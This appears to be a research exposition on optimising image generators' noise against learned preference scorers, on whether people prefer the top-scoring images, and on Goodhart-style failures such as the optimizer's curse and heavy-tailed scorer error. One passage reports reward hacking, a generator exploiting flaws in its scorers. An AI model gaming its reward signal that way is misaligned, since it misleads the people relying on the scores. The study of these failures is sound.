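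Improvement stops when the gradient is zero, which can happen in three ways. The image may be at a local peak of the scorer. The generator may have reached the limit of what it can produce, so that small changes to the noise no longer change the image. Or small changes to the noise may still change the image, but not in any direction that raises the score. Tang and colleagues illustrate the last case with a generator that can only produce points on a horizontal line, where each point's score is its height. Moving a point up would raise its score, but the generator can only move it sideways.

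The theorem guarantees that the search makes progress on S, whatever S measures. True preference, U, appears in neither the assumptions nor the conclusion, and the proof would work equally well if S measured the brightness of the image. Tang and colleagues tried brightness as the score, and a requested black duck came out white.

They also argue that searching all the noise can reach scores at least as high as searching the starting noise alone. For any starting noise, one can work out the additions z_1, …, z_T that would make the noisy sampler reproduce the deterministic sampler's image exactly. Every image available to the deterministic sampler is therefore available to the noisy one as well, and a maximum over a larger set can't be lower:

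max over x_T, z_1, …, z_T of S ≥ max over x_T alone of S.

This argument compares the best scores available to each search, but gradient ascent may not find either. Tang and colleagues found in experiments that the larger search also raises the score faster, both in a toy model and with an aesthetic scorer on Stable Diffusion, a widely used public image generator. They attribute this to finer control over each stage of the picture. A larger set of reachable images may also contain more that score highly for bad reasons.

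DNO with a penalty on improbable noise raised the average aesthetic score from 5.37 to 5.75 after one minute per image, 7.20 after three and 8.59 after five. Drawing images at random for ten minutes and keeping the best gave 6.53. The 50 denoising steps take up most of DNO's running time, and cutting them to 20 raised the one-minute score from 5.75 to 6.77.

### When the scorer returns only a number

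All of these methods need the scorer's gradient. A query-only scorer doesn't provide it, and estimating it by nudging one entry of the code at a time is hopeless for noise with many thousands of entries. Zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only the values of a function, instead changes all the entries at once in random directions. For a random direction ξ and a small distance μ, the program computes

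[S(G(z + μξ)) − S(G(z))]·ξ

and averages the result over several directions. Directions in which the score rises count positively, those in which it falls count negatively, and the average points roughly uphill.

The example score from the previous section, 2z₁ − z₂, shows why. Moving by μ in the direction (1, 1) raises the score by μ, and multiplying the direction by that rise gives (μ, μ). Moving by μ in the direction (1, −1) raises the score by 3μ, which gives (3μ, −3μ). The average of the two is (2μ, −μ), which is μ times the true gradient, (2, −1).

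Two well-chosen directions are enough to estimate the gradient when the code has two entries. With 10,000 entries and 16 random directions, the error in the estimate is typically about 25 times as long as the gradient, even for a simple linear score. Each update is then mostly error, so progress takes many updates whose errors cancel.

Tang and colleagues reduce the problem by estimating only what is hidden. The chain rule splits the gradient into the effect of the image on the score and the effect of the noise on the image. The searcher has the generator's weights and can compute the second part exactly, so only the first part needs an estimate. They tried two ways to make one. Hybrid-1 adds random grain to the pixels of the current image x and observes how the score changes:

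H₁ = average of [S(x + μξ) − S(x)]·ξ.

The trouble is that random grain takes the image outside the range of pictures for which the scorer is meaningful. Its answers then reflect its reaction to grain, which is of no use to someone who wants to know whether the heel should be higher. Hybrid-2 adds the perturbation to the noise z, draws a new image x′ = G(z + μξ), and uses the difference between the two images as the direction:

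H₂ = average of [S(x′) − S(x)]·(x′ − x).

The scorer receives only images that the generator drew. If x′ is the same boot with a slightly higher heel and it scores better, H₂ gains a component towards higher heels. The program then sends H₂ back through the generator as if it were the scorer's own gradient.

For small μ, H₂ is roughly the scorer's gradient weighted towards the changes that the generator makes most readily. Tang and colleagues describe it, a little loosely, as approximately proportional to the gradient itself. The difference does little harm, because the update to z still points in a direction that raises the score on average, and a change that the generator cannot make would be useless anyway.

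They compared the three methods on the aesthetic scorer, with its gradient hidden, and on the size of the image file after JPEG compression, which has no useful gradient. They gave the plain method 16 random directions, Hybrid-1 eight and Hybrid-2 four, so that each update took the same time. Hybrid-2 improved fastest and reached the highest final score on both. The plain method was slowest, and Hybrid-1 did badly on the aesthetic scorer. Using the true gradient, where available, still took far fewer updates than using any estimate. The hybrids also need the generator's weights, so someone who can only query the generator and the scorer has to use the plain method or one that does not use gradients at all.

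Bayesian optimisation belongs to the latter group and suits cases where only a few queries are practical. The program fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the codes it has tried and their scores. For any untried code, the model gives a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty. A simple rule is to pick the code with the highest sum of the two. A code with a prediction of 5 and an uncertainty of 2 would beat one with a prediction of 6 and an uncertainty of 0.5, because it has more chance of a very high score. The program queries the scorer on the chosen code, refits the model and repeats.

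The method can make progress with tens or hundreds of queries, but its statistical model becomes unreliable when the code has many entries. People therefore run it in a compact latent space rather than on pixels. A GAN code with 100 entries is already hard to search, and the full noise of a diffusion model has too many entries unless the search is first restricted to a few directions.

### Predicting good noise in one pass

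Even 20 seconds is long for a shop whose customer is waiting for a page to load. Another approach is to optimise once, during training, and teach a second network to turn random noise into better noise. In *Golden Noise for Diffusion Models* (2024), a network called NPNet makes a small change to the noise, based on the text prompt. It learns from examples filtered with HPSv2, one of the scorers in ReNO.

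Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, dispense with examples of good noise and train the network directly on the scorers. Their system, HyperNoise, takes a random draw z, computes a correction f(z), and passes z + f(z) to a fixed one-step generator. Training minimises the average of

½‖f(z)‖² − S(G(z + f(z))),

so a correction is worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than half its squared length. ReNO's penalty depends on the length of the noise after the change, whereas this one depends on how far the noise has moved.

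The penalty comes from defining the ideal noise distribution as the prior multiplied by e^S, the same weighting that Kang and colleagues used to choose among their 64 images. Getting as close as possible to this ideal means maximising the average score minus the KL divergence, which measures how far the new noise distribution is from the prior. When f changes slowly from one code to another, the KL divergence is approximately the average of ½‖f(z)‖². Passing the noise through a fixed generator cannot increase the divergence, so the same quantity also limits how far the distribution of images can move from the generator's usual output.

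The approximation is reliably accurate only if f changes very slowly. If the corrections for two codes a distance of 1 apart differ by at most 0.01, the error bound for a code with 10,000 entries is about 0.5. If they can differ by up to 0.1, the bound is about 54. Eyring and colleagues start training from a correction of zero, which makes the approximation exact at first but does not ensure that it stays accurate.

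HyperNoise was trained on about 70,000 prompts with the same four scorers as ReNO. It was tested on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the objects the prompt asked for, in the right numbers, colours and positions. SD-Turbo, SANA-Sprint and FLUX-schnell are fast generators, and the first two ran in a single step.

| Method | SD-Turbo | SANA-Sprint | FLUX-schnell |
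|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 0.49 (0.2 s) | 0.70 (0.2 s) | 0.68 (0.7 s) |
| HyperNoise | 0.57 (0.3 s) | 0.75 (0.3 s) | 0.72 (0.9 s) |
| Best of n random draws | 0.60 (10 s) | 0.79 (15 s) | – |
| ReNO | 0.63 (20 s) | 0.81 (30 s) | 0.76 (40 s) |

On GenEval, HyperNoise achieves roughly half of ReNO's improvement and adds only a fraction of a second to generation. Keeping the best of many random draws achieves about four-fifths of ReNO's improvement in half the time, without gradients. So most of the improvement on this benchmark comes from choosing among images the generator would have produced anyway. But GenEval checks whether an image follows its prompt, and a person can find an image accurate without wanting it.

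Adjusting the generator's own weights with the same scorers worked worse, lowering SANA-Sprint's one-step result from 0.70 to 0.67. Eyring and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking, where the generator learns to exploit flaws in the scorers. But a trained noise network is specific to the scorers it learned from. A shop with a different scorer for each customer would need to train a network for each, or a single network that also takes the customer's fifty taste numbers as input, whereas ReNO and DNO can use a new scorer immediately.

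No method has become standard. In 2025, Eyring and colleagues divided the field into methods that follow gradients and methods that score many candidates, and noted that both often take several minutes per image. *Dflow-SUR*, from the end of that year, still sends its gradients back through the whole sampling process. One-step generators make the gradient search practical for someone prepared to wait half a minute. Noise networks suit a service that must respond immediately and can use the same scorer for all users.

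## Do people prefer the images that score highest?

People often prefer a moderately optimised image to an unoptimised one, but they can also prefer images with far lower scores to those with the highest. Few studies have asked people which images they prefer, and fewer still have asked the person whose preferences the scorer was trained to predict. Much of the published evidence consists of scores from the scorer that guided the search or ratings from another model.

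### Scores from the scorer that guided the search

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test their designs on real users. Their scorer predicted which items customers had reviewed, which is evidence about real behaviour, but only towards photographs of existing products. The search then produced new images that scored higher than the best in the catalogue, but there is no data on how customers respond to them. The claim that customers would like the designs therefore assumes that the scorer is as accurate on generated images as on photographs. Kang and colleagues state this assumption, writing that from their model's perspective a high score ought to mean interest in a generated image too.

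They also measured image quality, which might have shown whether the search was ruining the pictures. The optimised images had an inception score of 7.65, the same as the best-scoring catalogue items, while randomly chosen catalogue photographs scored only 6.87. The inception score rewards pictures that a classifier can label easily, even if they are ugly. Since it puts small generated images well above ordinary product photographs, it is a poor guide to how good they look to a shopper.

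Kumar and colleagues argue that visual artefacts in the earlier images inflate the recommender's scores and give a "false sense of high user preference". If so, a higher score from a recommender of the same design is weak evidence that customers will like the new images better. Yet their headline result is a 16.7% rise in that score. They would need separate evidence that the artefacts had gone. They report a Fréchet inception distance for their own method but leave the entries for the earlier method blank. This measure compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones.

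The 16.7% increase also appears to be based on scores from two separately trained scorers. The earlier method's preference scores match those reported in 2017, as do its figures for image quality and diversity, and a fresh run with new random customers would be unlikely to reproduce all of them. If the new scorer gave scores 16.7% further from zero than the old one, the same images would rise from 7.68 to about the reported 8.97, with no change in anyone's predicted ranking. Scoring both sets of images with the new scorer would have removed this doubt, though not the doubt about artefacts.

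The journal's three reviewers did not raise either problem or ask for a test with customers, according to PeerJ's *Review History*. One objected that the experiments included only one rival method, and asked whether a seller might do as well with a picture of an existing item. Another objected that the rival method dated from 2017. The third cited the 16.7% as support for the method's effectiveness, and suggested feedback from real sellers only as future work.

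### Verdicts from another model

A second model can provide a more independent check, as long as the system was not also trained to please it. Ling, Wang and colleagues, in *RAGAR*, gave a recommender's ranking both jobs. Their system redraws an item to suit a user's history. It adjusts part of the generating system through training instead of searching over codes, and one of the training signals is how a recommender scores the new image for that user. They then measure how personal the result is by the change in the item's rank:

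ΔR = (old rank − new rank) / (1 + old rank).

An item that climbs from 10th place to 4th gets 6/11, or about 0.55. No climb can earn as much as 1, but a fall from 1st to 41st gives −20. On a set of clothing images, RAGAR had a ΔR of −19.8, and the five systems compared with it had between −23.0 and −54.0. By this measure, all six systems made the clothes less suited to the user than they were in the original pictures. But a few large falls from the top of the ranking can outweigh many climbs, so the negative figures don't show that most of the images ranked lower than the originals.

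In another test, however, Ling and colleagues replaced the original clothing pictures with RAGAR's versions, and a recommender placed the correct item in its top ten more often (a proportion of 0.193, up from 0.177). This may be useful to a shop, but it isn't good evidence that people like the new pictures. RAGAR uses the user's own history to draw each picture, so the picture contains clues about who it was made for. A recommender could use those clues to match the item to the user even if she disliked the new version.

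General-purpose models can also act as judges. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of noise optimisation that penalises images for moving away from the generator's usual output, and compares it with DNO, which optimises all the noise used in sampling. Both methods optimised images for 45 prompts, each naming an animal, with an aesthetic predictor as the scorer. OpenAI's GPT-4o then chose between each optimised image and an ordinary one from the same generator, an early version of Stable Diffusion.

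| Method | Mean aesthetic score | How often GPT-4o chose it over the unoptimised image |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 5.37 | – |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 60.0% |
| Best of 30 random draws | 6.04 | 51.1% |
| Best of 50 random draws | 6.11 | 55.6% |
| DNO | 9.04 | 42.2% |

DNO has by far the highest score and the lowest success rate, but the samples are small. DNO's 42.2% corresponds to 19 of the 45 prompts, and the chance of getting 19 or fewer heads in 45 tosses of a fair coin is nearly one in five. MIRA's 60% corresponds to 27 prompts, and the chance of getting 27 or more heads is about one in eight. The table is decent evidence that an enormous gain in score brought no comparable gain in success rate as judged by GPT-4o, but it can't establish that DNO made the images worse.

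The instructions given to GPT-4o also shaped its verdicts. Zhai and colleagues told it to look first at how well each image fitted the prompt and the target, and then to favour images without overly vibrant colours, extreme sharpening or unnatural lighting. Searching for a high aesthetic score tends to produce these faults. A person who likes vivid colours and had not been given these instructions would have judged differently.

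### Choices made by people

Zhai and colleagues also surveyed a hundred anonymous volunteers, using an online form that showed two images for the same prompt side by side in random order. Volunteers chose the image they would personally prefer to get, given their own trade-off between faithfulness to the prompt and aesthetics, or answered "neither/both", which counted as half a win for each method. They preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80.30% of comparisons, although DNO's averaged 3.4 points more on the score that both methods had optimised. GPT-4o had chosen MIRA's in 80.00%, so its instructions do not seem to have made its judgements differ much from people's on this pairing.

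The result shows that a higher score can go with a less popular image. But the volunteers never compared DNO's images with unoptimised ones, so their choices don't show whether the search made the pictures worse than ordinary output or just not as good as MIRA's. Inferring the answer from the other comparisons is unreliable. GPT-4o preferred MIRA's images to the unoptimised ones 60% of the time and to DNO's 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those figures imply that DNO should beat the unoptimised images only 27% of the time, but when GPT-4o compared them directly, DNO won 42% of the time.

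It is also unclear whether the volunteers disliked how DNO's pictures looked or how poorly they fit the prompt. The aesthetic predictor scores the image without using the prompt, and when Zhai and colleagues asked for a fly, DNO produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. DNO also averaged 22.96 on CLIPScore, which measures fit to the prompt, while MIRA averaged 25.96. A volunteer might have found DNO's picture more beautiful and still rejected it because the fly was missing.

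The margins were smaller when the scorer was HPSv2, which does take the prompt into account. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, volunteers preferred MIRA to DNO in 55.75% of comparisons. Zhai and colleagues used only 50 prompts for this trial, so another 50 could easily shrink or reverse that lead. They don't give the scores of the SDXL images, but on the older generator DNO and MIRA had almost the same average HPSv2 score, 0.287 and 0.285. If the scores were also this close on SDXL, the trial provides little evidence about whether people prefer higher-scoring images.

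The last trial used SDXL-Turbo, a one-step generator, and volunteers preferred MIRA to ReNO in 63.35% of comparisons. It isn't clear which scorers ReNO used. Zhai and colleagues say the trial optimised for HPSv2, but they also say that competing methods ran in their default configurations, and ReNO combines four scorers by default. If ReNO used HPSv2 alone, it lacked its main protection against the flaws of any single scorer. The two methods were optimising for different scores if ReNO used all four. In all three trials, the people who designed MIRA chose the prompts, the settings and the method to compare it with. This is normal in the field and no sign of bad faith, but an independent repetition would be stronger evidence.

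Eyring and colleagues compared optimised images with the same generator's unoptimised output, which the MIRA trials did not do. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and used just over a thousand prompts from the public collection PartiPrompts. The workers preferred SD-Turbo with ReNO to SD-Turbo alone 77% of the time. They also preferred it more than 60% of the time to each of three other generators, two of which take 50 steps per image. They preferred a stronger one-step generator with ReNO to Stable Diffusion 3, a commercial model, 54% of the time.

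Participants answered separate questions about looks and faithfulness to the prompt. Surprisingly, ReNO's advantage was larger on looks, even though its best-known gains are on benchmarks that check whether an image follows its prompt. The search therefore did more than correct errors such as the wrong number of objects. Eyring and colleagues caution that Mechanical Turk studies can be noisy, and they were testing their own method, but 77% over a thousand prompts is far too large a margin to be chance.

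Their data also allow a rough test for drift between the score and people's preferences. ImageReward, one of ReNO's four scorers, rose by 0.69 on SD-Turbo's images even when Eyring and colleagues left it out of the optimisation. If its points follow the Bradley–Terry scale, people should choose the optimised image about 67% of the time after a rise of 0.69. The workers chose it 77% of the time. This comparison is only approximate, because the images they saw came from a search that included ImageReward and had probably gained more than 0.69. Still, these results don't suggest that the score had diverged far from people's preferences after ReNO's 50 updates.

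The choice of scorer probably explains much of the difference between this result and DNO's heavy defeat. Eyring and colleagues briefly tried optimising an aesthetic predictor, and the scores rose but the images didn't always look better. They suspected that this predictor was easier to exploit because it ignores the prompt. DNO's images came from a search that maximised only a scorer of this kind, with a penalty on improbable noise.

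A search can also improve something other than liking, and memory is easier to check because people either recognise a picture or they don't. Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, looked for a single direction, θ, in the latent space of a GAN such that moving any code along it would change an image's predicted memorability by a chosen amount, α:

M(G(z + αθ)) ≈ M(G(z)) + α,

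where M is a network that predicts how well people will remember an image. They then showed people a stream of generated images and asked them to respond whenever one appeared for a second time. People recognised repeats more often when the images had moved in the direction of higher predicted memorability. The predictor had never learned from pictures made this way, yet it remained a useful guide to them.

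This is good evidence that a learned score can still predict people's responses after a search through a generator's codes. But the search was constrained. It used one direction for every image, so it couldn't exploit a weakness in the predictor that appears with only one image, and the experiment covered a limited range of α. People also tend to remember the same pictures, whereas their tastes in shoes differ a great deal.

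### Average taste and one person's taste

Disagreement matters here because most of these studies pool their judges' answers. Eyring and colleagues had an average of 495 workers for each pair of methods and divided about a thousand image pairs among them, or roughly two judgements per worker. A figure of 77% could mean that everyone prefers ReNO's images about three-quarters of the time, or equally that three-quarters of people nearly always prefer them and the rest nearly never do. The difference may not matter to someone building a general image service, but it does matter to a shop designing a boot for one customer.

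The scorers in the fashion studies predict individual customers' preferences. In Kumar and colleagues' results, the predicted gain more than halved when the modified items had to suit thousands of customers instead of one. If the scorer is right, more than half of the gain for one customer comes from her particular taste. Pooled judgements can't confirm that part, because other people wouldn't vote for a change that suits only her.

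Ling and colleagues came closer to testing personal fit, but they asked participants to judge on someone else's behalf. Fifty participants looked at five items from a user's history and ranked three pictures by how likely that user was to click on them. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were as follows.

| Images | Original picture | PMG, an earlier system | RAGAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 2.26 | 2.08 | 1.66 |
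| Film posters | 2.16 | 2.10 | 1.74 |
| Stickers | 2.18 | 2.24 | 1.58 |

The participants thought RAGAR's clothes more clickable than the originals, although the change in rank had been negative for the same set of clothing images. Their answers show that RAGAR's pictures visibly resemble the items in the user's history, but not whether the user would have clicked on them. A stranger who saw that a woman had bought two pairs of brown boots would probably guess that she wanted brown boots, but she may be especially unlikely to want a third pair. The sticker test had no real users, because Ling and colleagues made up each history by combining stickers from two randomly chosen themes.

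In *Brain-Computer Interface for Generating Personally Attractive Faces*, Spapé, Davis and colleagues (2021) tested generated faces on the same people whose preferences had shaped them. Thirty participants looked at GAN-generated faces while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. A classifier picked out the responses that indicated attraction, and the system combined the latent codes of the faces that had caused them into a new face. Each participant later judged the results alongside matched control faces in a double-blind test. The new faces agreed with the participants' own preferences more than 80% of the time.

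That is the best evidence in this group that a generator can serve an individual's taste. It is less reassuring about optimisation, because the system did not maximise a score. It combined the codes of faces that a person had just found attractive, which yields a face somewhere among them, in a region where her reactions are already known. A search that follows a gradient for hundreds of steps may end up far from anything she has seen. The participants had also reacted to many faces in one sitting, while Kang and colleagues had about six reviews per customer to learn from.

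A decisive experiment would combine the strengths of these studies. The shop would train the scorer on a customer's past choices and then show her, in random order and without saying where they came from:

- the image that the search produced for her
- the unoptimised image from which that search began
- the catalogue item with the highest score for her
- an image that the search produced for a different customer.

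She would choose between them in pairs. The unoptimised image tests whether the search helped at all, and the catalogue item tests whether it did better than an ordinary recommendation. The other customer's image helps separate personal taste from general appeal. If she likes it as much as her own, the search has found something that everyone likes, and the fifty numbers that describe her taste have added nothing. All four pictures would need to be the same size and sharpness, or she might pick the one that looked like a real photograph.

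Kang and colleagues' optimised images scored 9.6 points higher on average than images from random codes. Even with the wide spread of scores, this implies that customers should choose the optimised image more than nine times in ten. A few dozen customers would be enough to reveal a serious failure of that prediction. The advantage over the best catalogue items is harder to test, because the average gap implies that customers should prefer the optimised image only 62% of the time. The shop would need about 135 independent choices to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing that rate from 50%. A shop with thousands of visitors a day could collect enough choices for either test.

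Even then, the customer would be choosing between pictures, and a quick click on an attractive image is only a proxy for what she wants. The shop could measure that more directly by making a few of the winning designs and seeing which ones she buys and keeps.

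## Why can a high score fail to mean a liked image?

A scorer can rank a shop's stock quite well and still give its highest scores to images that the customer doesn't want. There are at least five reasons, and several can apply to the same image. The clicks and purchases used in training may record something other than taste. The image with the highest score tends to be one that the scorer overrates. The search can reach codes and images unlike any in the training data. An ordinary-looking image can have a feature that raises the score for a bad reason. A score computed from one picture leaves out things the customer cares about that the picture doesn't show.

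### What clicks and purchases record

Customers can buy only what the shop shows them, and price affects what they buy. Suppose the shop had too many brown boots last winter, put them at the top of every page and halved their price, and a lot of people bought them. The scorer is trained on pictures and clicks but not discounts, so it can only learn to associate the extra sales with how the boots look. Optimising for a higher score will then make shoes browner, although customers may have bought the boots because they were cheap.

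People also click on things they would rather not have clicked. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it out of reach. If the guest had eaten a bowl of salad instead, the host would probably be right to refill it.

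They turn this into a mathematical model of someone looking through posts or videos, with an impulsive self and a reflective self. They count the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is close to the definition of U as what she would choose after considering the matter. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability q. While interested, she gets an average value v from each item, and each item costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. The impulsive self draws her on to the next item with probability p, whether or not she has had enough. The expected number of items, T, and her expected net benefit, B, are

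T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

B = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the items she sees while still interested and the second covers those she sees afterwards. If B would be negative, she doesn't visit.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. She looks at five items on average and gets a benefit of 5. The company then changes its content, and the average rises to eight items. If the content has become more interesting, with q = 0.875, her benefit has risen to 8. If it has become more compulsive, with p = 0.75, her benefit has fallen to 2. A company that records only the length of visits can't tell which has happened. If it keeps making the content more compulsive, her benefit reaches zero when visits average ten items, and after that she stops coming.

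Compulsive items may also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.8 for each unit of p, her benefit rises from 5 to 6 at p = 0.5, then drops back to 5 by p = 0.75 and keeps falling, while her visits keep getting longer. Whether more engagement is good for her therefore depends on how the content changes. An image search has the same problem, because it also adjusts features of the content and only has a measure of behaviour to guide it. However, the model contains no data and concerns long browsing sessions. Buying a pair of boots usually takes more thought than letting the next video play, so impulse probably distorts purchases less than clicks.

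In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether people want what they engage with. They studied Twitter, whose ranking predicted actions such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw these tweets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

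Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets the ranking selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets. The selected political tweets were also much angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, people's behaviour conflicted with their stated preferences.

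The small overall advantage suggests that engagement is a usable but weak guide to what people want, and that it can fail badly for one kind of content. Survey answers have their own bias, because people may describe what they think they ought to want. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The ranking could choose only among existing tweets, whereas searching a generator's latent space can create new images to provoke the same reactions.

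The effect also depends on which behaviour a company counts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with those expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the feed promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. Users tended to like and repost posts that matched their values. This was much less true of replying, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, presumably because people often reply to argue. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

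These are correlations, and the analysis of users' own behaviour used 961 actions by 149 people. A replication found a slightly positive match between the promoted values and those of Republicans. Still, the same explanation could easily apply to a shop. A customer may click on a bizarre shoe to find out what it is, and that click looks the same in the data as one from somebody who wants to buy the shoe.

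### Choosing the highest score also chooses errors

Even if the labels recorded taste perfectly, a scorer trained on a limited number of them would make errors. Write the score as

S = U + ε,

where ε is the error, and suppose that U and ε are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. S then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 64 random draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best of 64 images scores about 3.31.

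Only half of that excess is real. For normal variables, the expected true preference given a score s is

E[U | S = s] = s × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(ε)) = s/2,

so the winning image is only about 1.66 points better than average, and error accounts for the rest. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 3.31 predicts that the customer would choose the winner over an average image about 96% of the time, while a gap of 1.66 predicts about 84%. The scorer has no general bias here, because the errors of all 64 images average out to about zero. But an image with a large positive error is more likely to come first, so the winner's error is usually positive.

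Choosing by the noisy score still gets her about 71% of the 2.34-point improvement over an average image that a perfect scorer would have given her. Kang and colleagues also began with 64 random codes, but they optimised each one before choosing, so their selection was much stronger than a choice among 64 random images.

A chosen option tends to turn out worse than its estimate, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) combines this with Goodhart's law under the name "Goodhart's curse" and concludes that optimising a measure, even weakly, makes missing the target more likely. In the normal example, this conclusion holds for the shop's forecast but not for the shoe, which is worse than predicted but still much better than a random one.

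A shop that knew the two variances could correct the forecast by halving every score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests that this form of Goodhart's law is the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics supplies the correction. But the same image still ranks first after every score is halved, and the choice can change only if the shop knows which scores are less reliable and shrinks those more.

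The real gain from selection can also vanish, depending on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually becomes larger than e^(−tx) for every positive t, however small. Extreme values are then rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when someone accepts only outputs whose score is at least t, and then raises t. They write U for the proxy and V for the true value, but in the notation used here their result is

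E[U | S ≥ t] → E[U] as t → ∞.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the outputs with the highest scores are no better, on average, than outputs chosen at random if U and the error ε are independent, ε meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and very high values of U are sufficiently rarer than very large errors. They also prove the opposite for errors whose tail shrinks faster than any exponential. In that case, if U has no upper limit, the average U of the accepted outputs also rises without limit.

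The difference can be large even at moderate scores. Suppose U is normal with a variance of 1, and compare two kinds of error, both with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.75. One is normal. The other starts as a power law, whose chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ for any x of at least 1, and is then shifted down by 1.5 to bring its mean to 0. The table gives the average U of the accepted images.

| Lowest accepted score | Average U with normal error | Average U with power-law error |
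|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 11.5 | 0.14 |

If the score's error follows a power law, raising the minimum accepted score from 3 to 20 makes the accepted images worse. An image's true quality, U, exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws, while the error exceeds 10 about once in 1,500. An image that scores 10 therefore almost certainly has a huge error and close to average quality. If the error is normally distributed, an image that scores 10 most likely has both a fairly large U and a fairly large error, so U keeps rising with the score.

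To find out which case is realistic, Kwa and colleagues tested two text scorers on tens of thousands of sequences, some random and some written by a language model. Most sets of scores looked approximately normally distributed, but one set of random sequences gave an ambiguous result. Scores without heavy tails suggest that the errors don't have them either, but don't prove it, and image scorers may behave differently.

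Independence is the more doubtful assumption. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, U is again normal with a variance of 1, but the scorer makes errors only on middling items, those with U between −1 and 1. These errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2, so they aren't heavy-tailed, and they average zero at every level of U. Yet almost all the items with extremely high scores are middling, because only middling items have errors that can raise their scores. The average U of the accepted items again falls back to zero.

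El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the distribution's tail determines which form occurs. In the examples above, the highest-scoring items end up no better than average. They would be worse than average only if large positive errors occurred mainly in items that people dislike. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of link between error and dislike explains why other researchers have found that true performance falls under optimisation. A search over images can create such a link by leaving the training data, exploiting a shortcut, or sacrificing something the score doesn't measure.

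### Codes and images outside the training data

A generator learns to turn typical draws from its prior into pictures. When the prior is a normal distribution with many dimensions, typical draws lie far from the point of highest probability density. For a code with 100 entries, each from the standard normal distribution, the density is highest where every entry is zero, about 5 × 10²¹ times as high as at a typical draw. But each squared entry averages 1, so the squares usually sum to about 100, which makes the code's length about 10. The chance of drawing a code shorter than 5 is less than one in ten trillion.

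The density is the probability per unit of volume, and there is very little volume near zero. In 100 dimensions, the volume of a thin shell of radius r is proportional to r⁹⁹ and the density is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so their product is greatest at r = √99, or about 9.95. A search that maximised the density to keep its code probable would move the code towards zero, where training supplied practically no examples.

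Kang and colleagues drew each of the 100 entries in a latent code uniformly between −1 and 1. The average squared entry is then 1/3, so a typical code has a length of √(100/3), or about 5.8, and nearly all codes have lengths between 5 and 6.6. A code at a corner of the permitted range, where every entry is 1 or −1, has a length of 10. That is typical under the normal prior but far longer than usual under the uniform prior. This can't be detected from the uniform prior's density, which is the same at the corner as everywhere else in the range.

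Tang and colleagues demonstrated the consequence with a small diffusion model trained on points in a plane. The points lay in a ring, between 0.8 and 1.2 units from the centre, and the score was

S(x) = −(x₁ − 1.4)² − (x₂ − 1.4)²,

which is highest at (1.4, 1.4), almost two units from the centre. The best point within the ring is on its outer edge and scores about −0.61, so a search restricted to the kind of points that the generator had learned would have stopped there. After 1,000 steps of gradient ascent, every point had left the ring.

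The failure in this example comes from the generator, since the scorer measures the distance to the target correctly everywhere in the plane. Tang and colleagues explain that the search moves the noise into regions the prior almost never samples, where the network has learned little and its output can be badly wrong. For the shop, the equivalent is an object that no longer looks much like a shoe.

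In a test on Stable Diffusion with brightness as the score, a black duck had turned white after 50 optimisation steps. As brightness rose in the same test with other animals, automatic ratings of how well the image matched the prompt fell, as did the estimated likelihood of the noise under the prior.

Tang and colleagues treat the white duck as another case of leaving the training data. This is reasonable if the relevant data is what the model draws when asked for a black duck. But a white duck is an ordinary picture, and the brightness score was not designed to measure whether the duck was black. The example is therefore at least as much a case of a goal that omits part of the request. Zhai and colleagues got a more extreme result when they asked for a white cat and rewarded darkness. The search produced an almost completely black image, even though it penalised improbable noise.

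Tang and colleagues deliberately chose brightness and darkness as difficult goals because they conflict directly with the prompt. When they used scorers trained on people's judgements instead, the estimated probability of the noise fell much more slowly. A shop's scorer, which learned from the same kind of pictures as the generator, probably pushes the noise toward improbable values less strongly than a brightness score does.

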